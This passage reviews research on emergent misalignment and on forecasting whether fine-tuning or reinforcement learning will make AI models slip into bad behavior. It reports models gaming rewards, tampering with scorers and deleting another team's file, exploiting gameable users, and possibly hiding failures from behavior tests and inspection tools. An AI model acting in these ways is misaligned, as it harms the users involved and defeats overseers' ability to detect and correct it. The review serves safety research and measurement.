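A little training on one narrow subject can be enough to make a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the insecure code had the strongest effect on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

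Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on the standard test. The second control contained the same answers as the original dataset, so counting bad answers isn't enough to measure the distance. Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

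Training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the training answers, is another possible unit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several narrow datasets, and in most cases a lower loss went with more misalignment on unrelated questions. To look for a way to learn the narrow task without this side effect, they compared 29 learning schedules, which are plans for raising and lowering the size of the updates during training, on one model and one set of risky financial advice. A successful schedule would have produced both a lower loss and a better safety score than some other schedule.

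With 24 test questions about harmful topics, the search seemed to succeed, because one run with a lower loss scored about 16 points better out of 100. With 320 questions, the largest such difference was 2 points, so most of the apparent success was noise. The correlation between loss and the harmlessness score was 0.75 on the 320 questions and 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions.

Loss is convenient because every fine-tuning run already records it. But it can't rank models trained on different data, since the same loss means something different for medical advice and for code. Training data that doesn't look bad can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the most upvoted human answers from a chemistry forum, and the models became misaligned on unrelated questions, although less so than models trained on the most downvoted answers.

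### Predicting which questions go wrong

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which questions would get bad answers using only the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the training prompts and average its activations to find their center.
2. Run it on 822 user questions that someone could answer harmfully, and measure how far each question's activations are from that center.
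3. Fine-tune the model, and have another language model rate how evil its answers are.
4. Sort the questions by distance, divide them into groups of up to 20, and compare the average ratings.

Questions closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the pattern comes from the training, not the questions.

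The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because averaging over groups removes the variation between individual questions and because Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation. For individual questions, Zhang and colleagues could explain between 20% and 50% of the variation in safety scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. In three of the four datasets that Li and colleagues used (all except the insecure code), the closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

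These results rank questions rather than models. We can't use them to determine whether one model needs less bad training than another, or whether a planned run will cause any misalignment. They are more useful for designing the behavior test, because they suggest including questions that the model represents similarly to the training prompts.

Li and colleagues found no single direction for misalignment in a model's activations, which would have let us measure every model's distance along it. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment increased.

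The format of the data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets so that, for example, the same bad medical advice appeared inside a program instead of a conversation. On average, changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5%. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise reports that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts share an underlying structure, and when the model has learned the bad behavior more reliably.

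Pretraining can change the distance too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version, and varied the share of misaligned versions in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. The share had little effect on how broadly misalignment later spread for an easy task, but for a harder task the spread seemed to depend on whether the pretraining data had included the misaligned version. This fits Gan and Isola's finding that the variety of the training data determines which skills are nearby.

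### Good data can hide the problem

Bad examples usually make up only part of a training set. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. They tested the resulting models on the standard questions, then added a system prompt that asked the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data.

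On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code was enough to make 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's misaligned. If distance is the share of bad data needed to push misaligned answers past 5%, it is more than 90% on the standard questions and at most 20% with the coding prompt.

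The cue can be much subtler than a coding template. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

More bad data doesn't always make a model behave worse. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o with the coding prompt gave more misaligned answers at some intermediate shares of insecure code than at higher ones. The rate of misaligned answers can therefore rise above a limit and fall back below it as the share of insecure code grows, so we should record the rate at every share tested as well as the share where it first crosses the limit.

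*ContextLift* (2026) describes the same weakness in a defense. Mixing general safety data into harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6%. Adding one sentence that mentioned the subject of the harmful data brought the rate back up to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical advice. Repeating the same safety examples didn't help, but putting a sentence describing a situation before the requests in the safety data did, especially if the situation came from the same field as the harmful data.

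Researchers have disagreed about whether mixing in good data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the standard test, which uses short questions. Longer questions substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The paper also identifies a region of the models' activations that predicted whether a set of good data would prevent emergent misalignment. Rewriting the good data to fall inside that region substantially reduced misalignment in both models.

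Training on good data after the bad data doesn't completely remove the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to almost zero on the standard questions, but with the coding prompt it was about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

### Equally safe models that relapse at different speeds

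A model's training history can affect how quickly it becomes unsafe again, even if its current behavior doesn't reveal that history. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models in three sizes. One model in each pair received only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before the same safety training. Afterward, both complied with fewer than 1% of 320 harmful requests. The researchers then trained both on the same harmful examples and repeated the test after every 200 examples.

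| Parameters | Earlier harmful training? | Harmful compliance at the start | After 200 examples | After 600 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No | 0.2% | 18.5% | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Yes | 0.4% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion | No | 0.2% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 40.7% |
| 4 billion | Yes | 0.0% | 44.8% | 44.4% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | No | 0.1% | 43.3% | 48.6% | 45.8% |
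| 7 billion | Yes | 0.0% | 47.3% | 52.0% | 51.5% |

After 200 training examples, the models with a harmful past complied more often at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter models the difference was 12 percentage points, but it had almost disappeared by 800 examples. For the 7-billion-parameter models it was 4 points after 200 examples, and the standard deviation across repeated runs was 7 or 8 points. Three runs per model aren't enough to establish a difference that small.

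The amount of training also changes which size of model appears most affected by its history. After 200 examples, the gap between the two histories was largest at 4 billion parameters and smallest at 7 billion. After 1,000 examples, it was the other way around.

The choice of limit matters just as much. With a limit of 40% compliance, the 4-billion-parameter model with a harmful past crossed it by the first test, at 200 examples, and the other model crossed it at 800, so the first model was four times as close. With a limit of 30%, both models had crossed it by the first test, so the measurement shows no difference between them.

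Here too, the comparison depends on whether training is measured in examples or updates. The safety training used 1,000 examples in batches of 64, which makes about 16 updates. The harmful training used batches of 4, so its first 200 examples made 50 updates, and these were enough to undo a good part of the safety training. That is a fifth as many examples as the safety training used, but about three times as many updates.

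Memory of the training examples, rather than a general tendency toward harm left by the earlier training, may explain the faster relapse. The experiment used one set of 1,000 prompts with safe and harmful answers, so the models with a harmful past were probably relearning answers they had already seen. This could have sped up the relapse even though the test requests were separate.

Before the second round of harmful training, Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of the first. They translated the models' internal activations into lists of 20 candidate words and counted the words that named harmful goals or the means to achieve them. When refusing a request, models that had been through the first round generally had more of these words in their lists. The largest average difference was small, about one extra word in every nine or ten lists.

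### A behavior must appear before reinforcement learning can reward it

Fine-tuning on examples shows the model the bad behavior. Reinforcement learning on a model's own replies can reward only what the model produces, so the distance depends partly on the starting rate. The arithmetic is the same as for drawing policies at random: if attempts are independent, a behavior with starting rate p appears at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a run with a million attempts, this gives:

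| Starting rate | Expected number of appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

In a run of about 1 million attempts, a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000 is almost certain to appear, while one with a rate of 1 in 10 million has only about a 10% chance. A test of 10,000 replies would probably find neither behavior and so fail to distinguish the two models. With 10 million attempts, the rarer behavior's chance of appearing rises to 63%.

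Real attempts aren't independent, because a model is more likely to cheat on some tasks than on others. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time on one task in 10,000 and never on the rest. Its average rate is still 1 in 100,000. If a training run uses 1,000 tasks and attempts each 1,000 times, the chance that it includes a vulnerable task is only about 10%. If it does, the model will cheat about 100 times on that task, which is plenty for the reward to reinforce. Treating attempts as independent and using the average rate therefore overstates the chance that cheating appears at all and understates how often it appears when it does.

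Training may also fail to reinforce a bad behavior that appears only once. GRPO, a common training algorithm, generates several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that get a higher reward than the others. If one reply out of five cheats and the other four pass honestly with the same reward, the cheating isn't reinforced. If the other four fail, training reinforces only the cheating reply. Rare cheating is therefore most likely to become more common on tasks that the model can't yet solve honestly.

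The same model can learn bad behavior more easily under a different training algorithm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* contrasts GRPO with an earlier method that collected 160 conversations, one per prompt, and trained on the 10 with the highest rewards and the 10 with the lowest. A behavior that occurs 1% of the time has a 5% chance of appearing among five replies to one prompt, but an 80% chance among 160 conversations. If it earns an unusually high reward there, training will reinforce it.

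### Safety training as a buffer

If safety training makes bad behavior rare enough, reinforcement learning may never find it. The April 2026 experiments in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* tested this idea by training 11 chat models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings:

- a life coach talks with people about problems such as drug use
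- a general chatbot advises people who are considering something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking
- a chatbot discusses politics

Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging a bad idea or for sharing their political views. The other half preferred sensible or balanced answers. A model could also earn reward from gameable users in harmless ways. In both advice settings, for example, asking the user questions raised the reward.

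A separate language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation. The experimenters calculated the HEX gap, the average rating for gameable users minus the average for the others, and recorded its largest value during training. If a model averages 7 with gameable users and 2 with the others, the gap is 5. The gap measures how much more a model exploits gameable users, but it doesn't capture exploitation that is equal across both groups, so a model that averages 7 with both has a gap of 0.

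With the life coach, larger models exploited users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the HEX gap. In the other two settings, larger models exploited users more, with correlations of 0.81 for general advice and 0.72 for politics.

To find out why, the experimenters made the general-advice setting more like the life-coach setting, step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and exploitation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users made little further difference. The correlation came close to the life-coach result only when gameable users also stopped writing in a way that asked for approval. Larger models seem better at noticing explicit reasons for caution, but also subtle signs that a user wants approval.

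The experimenters attribute the buffer to safety training rather than size. In the life-coach setting, two models with about 7 billion parameters and no chat training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But this comparison doesn't isolate safety training, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, including the instruction to act as a therapist.

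The models' first replies were of little use in predicting how much they would later exploit users. With the life coach, the Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a HEX gap of zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's gap did not increase for the first half of its 300 training steps, then rose sharply and overtook those of the two smaller models. This model would have ranked among the safest at step 150, but by the end it exploited users more than models that had started doing so much earlier.

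The experimenters conclude that a model's replies before training don't predict how easily training will make it behave badly. Their evidence is limited. They sampled only 100 replies from each model before training, and they report how the initial gap correlates with the model's size, ability and score on a test of flattery, but not with the final gap. A behavior that appears in 1 of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, but a 78% chance of appearing at least once in the roughly 1,500 replies that the model gave to gameable users during training.

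Rarity isn't the whole explanation, though. The experimenters also measured the probability each model assigned to harmful replies, which doesn't require the model to produce one. Within each family, the larger models assigned them lower probabilities, but this pattern did not reverse between settings as the training results did.

The buffer might also fail in a longer run. In 1,500 replies, a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 1.5% chance of appearing. In a million replies it is almost certain to appear, so a model that stayed safe for 300 steps could still start behaving badly later.

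Training on another model's replies bypasses the buffer, because the bad behavior no longer has to come from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that told it to answer trivia incorrectly. Training on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had written itself still caused misalignment. Under the same prompt, 11.6% of its replies to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers.

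### From cheating to broader misbehavior

Learning to cheat can lead to worse behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to hack rewards in real production training environments. According to the summary in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the models also became misaligned on safety tests and realistic agentic tasks. Later training from human feedback left one model misaligned only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues compare this pattern to their own results with insecure code.

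For such a model, the distance to more serious misbehavior may be roughly the same as the distance to cheating on a programming task. MacDiarmid and colleagues weakened this relationship in several ways, including using more varied safety training and telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The second method resembles the experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on insecure code was less damaging when the requests said the code was for teaching.

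### Why a cheating rate isn't a chance of slipping

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models on 25 scenarios and scores each model by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

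These rates describe finished models. The chance of slipping is the share of training runs that turn an acceptable model into an unacceptable one, and we can estimate it only by repeating the training. If 3 of 20 runs from the same starting model end in frequent cheating, the estimated chance is 15%, whether that model initially cheated 0.8% or 0.008% of the time.

A finished model's cheating rate is relevant to further training because it is the rate at which that training starts. But even the lowest rate in the tracker, 0.8%, is high for reinforcement learning. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts involves cheating is 99.97%, so training would almost certainly find the behavior whether it started from the best model or the worst. How the rate then changes depends on how much extra reward cheating earns and how strong the penalty is for moving away from the starting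 model.

The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating occurs in. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that cheats in 20% of runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24. If the next round of training consists of tasks like that one scenario, the second model starts out cheating 25 times as often as the first.

The true rates may be higher than the measured ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the language model that reviews the runs may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behavior.

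A low rate may also come from recent safety training that further training could quickly undo. The two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models started with nearly identical compliance rates, but after training on 200 harmful examples, their rates were 12 points apart.

Finally, how often a model behaves badly can change a great deal without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. Among those who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier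 seen only an empty record. If agents share their work during reinforcement learning, there may be far more cheating for the reward to reinforce than a test of agents working alone would suggest.

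## Checking whether a measurement predicts training outcomes

A measurement taken before training is useful only if the models that score badly on it also slip more often afterward. Checking this takes six steps:

1. Write down the behavior test, the limit at which a model counts as bad, how to draw small changes to its weights and how large to make them.
2. Measure many models before training any of them.
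3. Train several copies of each model on the same data or reward, for the same length of time.
4. Record what share of each model's copies slip.
5. Use some model families to work out how the measurement relates to slips, then predict the slips in the other families.
6. Compare the errors with those of simple predictors, such as the starting rate and the model's size.

*Alignment Forecasting* offers one way to set the limit in advance. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on six harmless question-and-answer datasets to measure how much its rate of misaligned answers drifts under any training. They counted a failure only if the rise was statistically significant and exceeded the average drift by a set number of standard deviations. For example, if harmless training raises the rate by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the set number is 2, the rise has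 to exceed 1.3 points. If significance were the only test, a rise of 0.5 points could count as a failure.

The training used for this check has to make some models misaligned but not all. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. About 28% of the open models' runs left the model significantly more misaligned than its secure-code copy. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they trained became misaligned, so those runs could not test whether a measurement predicts which models will.

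The length of training matters for the same reason. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment on code, the last checkpoint without misalignment ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. "The same training" is also ambiguous. Schreiber and Goldstein used a rule to set each model's learning rate instead of using one rate for all. Cutting GPT-4o's rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. A different rule might therefore have produced a different list of slips.

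### How small samples mislead

A useless measurement ranks two models correctly half the time, which is why the comparison of LLaMA2 and Vicuna is such weak evidence for VISAGE. Five models have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a useless measurement gets the whole order right once in 120 tries. A nearly perfect order is much easier to get by luck:

| Number of models | Chance of a perfect order | Chance of a perfect order or one with a single neighboring pair swapped |
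|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

These chances apply to one measurement chosen in advance. If researchers try ten unrelated useless measurements on five models, the chance that at least one produces a perfect or nearly perfect order is 1 − (1 − 0.042)¹⁰, or 35%. Choosing the noise scale or the threshold after seeing the slips also raises the chance, though by less if the versions of the measurement give similar results.

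Twelve models from four families may provide little more evidence than four models if models in the same family tend to fail together. Holding out whole families guards against this, because a formula then can't succeed just by having been fitted to related models.

Chance also affects whether a model slips. Five of the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment became significantly misaligned in at least one of two runs on insecure code, but only two did so in both. Suppose model A slips in 30% of runs and model B in 60%, so a perfect measurement ranks B as riskier. If we train each model once, B slips and A doesn't 42% of the time, the reverse happens 12% of the time, and otherwise both slip or neither does. With 20 runs each, B slips more often than A about 97% of the time.

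### What simple predictors already achieve

Across Schreiber and Goldstein's 13 models, parameter count had a correlation of 0.67 with the extra misalignment that insecure code caused. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.89. With 100 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.55 to 0.77.

A new measurement would still have trouble predicting better than model size on these data. AUROC scores a predictor by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random model that became misaligned than to a random one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Sorting the 12 open models by size scores 0.925 for picking out the two that became misaligned in both runs. Two cases are too few to show much, and the direction of the relationship with size may not hold for other training. In the three simulated settings that tested safety training as a buffer, larger models exploited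 users less in one and more in the other two.

Unexpectedly, models that were better aligned at the start worsened more, with a correlation of −0.60. Schreiber and Goldstein report a p-value of 0.002, which fits a sample of 24 runs, two for each of 12 models. But two runs of the same model share a starting score, so they aren't independent. Counting each model once would give a p-value of about 0.04.

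*Alignment Forecasting* found the same reversal in the closest existing test of whether anyone can predict slips before training. The experimenters fine-tuned 17 models on selections from 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. They built a forecasting formula from the results of the 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 strongest, using new datasets. A failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases.

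| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's starting rate | 0.41 |
| How often this kind of failure emerged in earlier runs | 0.71 |
| Both of these | 0.74 |
| Both, plus a language model's assessment of the dataset | 0.80 |

A score of 0.41 is worse than guessing. For a given kind of failure, the models that developed it tended to start with a slightly lower rate of it. The experimenters think this is mostly a side effect of measuring failure by how much the rate rises, because a model that starts higher has a smaller measured gain. The starting rate might predict better if failure meant crossing a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and training takes one model from 1% to 4% and another from 4% to 6%. The first model's rate rises more, but only the second model crosses the limit. Both studies also used fine-tuning on examples, and the starting rate should matter more in reinforcement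 learning.

The test did not hold out whole model families. Four of the five test models had close relatives among the 12 weaker ones. For example, GPT-4.1 had GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The AUROC also depended on which models and datasets were held out, ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 when the experimenters repeated the test with 200 random divisions.

Their training results suggest that measuring the model alone can only partly predict whether a failure emerges. Differences between datasets accounted for 33% of the variation in whether one emerged, differences between models for 19%, and the kind of failure for 8%. The other 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from noise. A single number for each model would therefore have explained at most about a fifth of the variation in these runs. Measurements that also use the planned training data, for example by moving the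 weights along its gradient, could explain some of the rest.

A good AUROC isn't enough for deciding whether to start a training run, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every forecast by ten wouldn't change it. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) found in 17 benchmarks for AI agents that a similar score can hide poor estimates of difficulty. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalizes such errors. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the formula scored 0.134, where lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same information, had almost the same AUROC (0.785) but a Brier score of 0.206. Forecasting 25% every time, roughly the rate in the earlier runs, would have scored 0.174.

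### Predicting how hard a task is to learn

Bad-policy density describes a task rather than a model, so the closest precedents for validating it come from research on how hard tasks are to learn. Nkhumise and colleagues recommend starting with closely related tasks whose order of difficulty is known, such as the robot-arm tasks that measures based on random policies ranked in the wrong order. Standard benchmarks, such as balancing a pole and driving up a hill, differ from one another in too many ways to serve as a first check.

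Conserva and colleagues instead held the task fixed and changed what the agent observed. They tested measures that come from small problems, including the diameter (the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between) and the suboptimality gaps:

gap(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the best possible value from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and acting optimally afterward. The gap V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is how much value is lost by taking action a. In the three-state chain, going left instead of right lowers the value by 0.83 in state 1, 1.97 in state 2 and 2.09 in state 3. Smaller gaps take more data to detect, so the usual measure of how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones adds up the reciprocals, which gives 1/0.83 + 1/1.97 + 1/2.09, or about 2.2.

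Conserva and colleagues built many versions of four games. Two were small games with fewer than 100 states, a simple grid and frozen lake, which is a grid with holes to avoid. The other two were the video games Freeway and Breakout, and their largest versions had millions of states. They trained DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on each version five times with images and five times with a short list of numbers describing the state. The diameter and the gaps are the same for both inputs because they don't depend on what the agent sees. They then fitted formulas to predict regret, the total reward lost during training compared with an optimal policy. The formulas used the diameter, the gaps and the effective horizon, and could also adjust for the type of game and input where these varied.

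| Results that the formula had to fit | Variation in regret explained |
|---|---|
| All games, both inputs | 9% |
| All games, images only | 30% |
| All games, compact descriptions only | 60% |
| Simple grids, both inputs | 42% |
| Frozen lake, both inputs | 96% |
| Freeway, both inputs | 67% |
| Breakout, both inputs | 92% |

The high figures are weaker evidence than they look. In Freeway, only the type of input had a significant effect, so the measures of difficulty added little to the prediction. For Frozen Lake, the study lists only 12 combinations of map, randomness and input. Four predictors unrelated to the outcome would on average explain 36% of the variation among 12 results.

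The form of the input matters to a network because it treats similar-looking inputs similarly. The measures assume an agent that doesn't do this because it keeps a separate table entry for each state. DQN did worse with images than with compact descriptions in the simple grids, but better with images in Freeway and Breakout, where a compact description has to list many objects. Bad-policy density wouldn't reflect these differences either, because it is the same for both inputs.

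The frozen lake results also show that the choice of outcome can change the conclusion. Without added randomness, DQN's final score was 0.00 with images and 0.96 or 0.98 with compact descriptions, yet the type of input had no significant effect on regret. One possible reason is that regret adds up losses over the whole run, so an agent that learns late can have almost as much regret as one that never learns.

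### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a measure based on a simple planning procedure:

1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the end of the episode, and repeat this m times.
3. Take the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward, then start again from the next state.

With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T × Aᵏ × m × T steps in total. Because m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the total can also be written as T² × A^H, where:

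H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the procedure at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, if a task has two actions and 50 steps, and the procedure succeeds with k = 1 and m = 32, then H is 1 + 5 = 6 and the procedure needs 160,000 steps. Trying whole sequences of 50 actions could take about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this estimate with older ones on the 155 benchmark tasks. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of these tasks. The correlations cover only those 95, while the AUROC measures how well each predictor separates them from the other 60.

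| Predictor | Rank correlation with the steps PPO needed | AUROC for whether PPO succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Number of steps ahead that the agent must plan, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Time to try every action in every state by acting at random | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Steps that DQN needed | 0.77 | 0.84 |

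The effective horizon predicted PPO's results slightly better than actual training with another algorithm did. The best cutoff classified 86% of the tasks correctly, compared with 61% for always predicting success. But the researchers chose the cutoff using the same tasks, so it might do worse on new ones.

They also tested whether the measure could predict the effect of changing the reward, which is closer to what a developer would want. They made 77 new versions of gridworld tasks by adding helpful intermediate rewards. The predicted change in training time correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The older estimate based on planning ahead did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70).

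The original measure applies only to tasks without randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended it by replacing the averages in the planning procedure with a neural network's predictions. The researchers tested the new algorithm, SQIRL, on versions of the 155 tasks in which each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. Among the tasks that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation between the numbers of steps they needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN. This supports the explanation of why training succeeds, but it isn't a forecast, because the researchers had to train SQIRL on each task and search for settings that worked.

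Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, looked for a deeper cause. They call a policy incoherent if it chooses actions without taking into account how it will act later. Suppose a runner can take a safe forest trail or a ridge trail that is faster if the runner makes the right turn later. A runner who expects to choose the turn at random takes the forest trail, even if they would have made the right turn. In 140 small random tasks, incoherence had a correlation of only 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in that estimate.

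The effective horizon was also one of the predictors that worked poorly for Conserva and colleagues. This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' result because Laidlaw and colleagues compared different tasks without varying the input within a task, while Conserva and colleagues deliberately varied it, and the measure doesn't account for how a network generalizes. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the task's states and transitions, which nobody could build for a language model. Even a perfect version would predict only whether training reaches a high reward. If the reward is flawed, a task could be rated easy because the model quickly learns to cheat.

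### Failures that a behavior test can't see

A validated measurement would tell a developer how often a particular kind of training makes a particular kind of model slip. Alignment difficulty is a broader question. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an online essay that builds on an idea from Chris Olah of Anthropic, ranks possible answers by which technique would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform the world:

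| Level | What would be enough | Would testing behavior reveal the failures? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without clearly bad goals | Yes |
| 2–3 | Feedback from people, then also from AI systems | Yes |
| 4–5 | Methods that let people judge work they couldn't judge unaided | Only if the judges are better than unaided people |
| 6 | Judging the model's internal processes as well | No, even with perfect feedback on behavior |
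| 7 | Experiments on contained, dangerous systems | No, and the models also evade tools that inspect their internals |
| 8 | A theory of how models generalize, worked out in advance | Perhaps only once it is too late |

At level 9, developers would have to abandon deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. Above level 3, the essay assumes that a model with perfect scores from human judges has probably learned to tell them what they want to hear. The order of the levels is the essay's guess, and the levels aren't evenly spaced.

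Any count of bad policies that relies on a behavior test misses policies that behave well only while being tested. Suppose 1,000 small changes to a model produce 20 versions that misbehave openly and 100 that misbehave only when nobody is checking. The measured share of bad neighbors would be 2%, but the true share would be 12%. If developers then train against the test until no version fails it, the measured share would be zero, but all 100 hidden failures could remain.

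The validation procedure wouldn't catch the error, because it uses the same test to count slips. A measurement could predict all the slips the test detects and still miss those that models conceal. Low predicted and observed slip rates would be good news if alignment is at levels 1 to 3, but we would also expect them if capable models were hiding their failures.

The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether alignment methods work beyond the cases used to test them. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training models on insecure code before they showed significant misalignment, then tested them with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as a copy trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version. In *Alignment Forecasting*, removing suspicious examples from ordinary training data often reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions,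 but in longer conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement over unfiltered data was within the margin of error.

Neither result shows that a model was concealing anything. Dubiński and colleagues' retrained GPT-4o also looked safe on the standard questions but misbehaved more with a coding prompt, and a more varied behavior test can find that kind of failure. Concealment is harder to test for because the model changes its behavior in response to the test. Experimenters could train some models to hide a known behavior, then check whether a measurement flags them when the people running it don't know which models they are. Success would be encouraging, but a model trained to conceal something may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so on its own.

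A relationship found in weaker models between measurements and slips could also fail without warning at Level 8, where the essay assumes that AI systems at some point suddenly become much more capable and earlier alignment methods stop working. The forecasting formula in *Alignment Forecasting* did carry over from 12 weaker models to 5 stronger ones, but the weakest of the 5 was barely more capable than the strongest of the 12.
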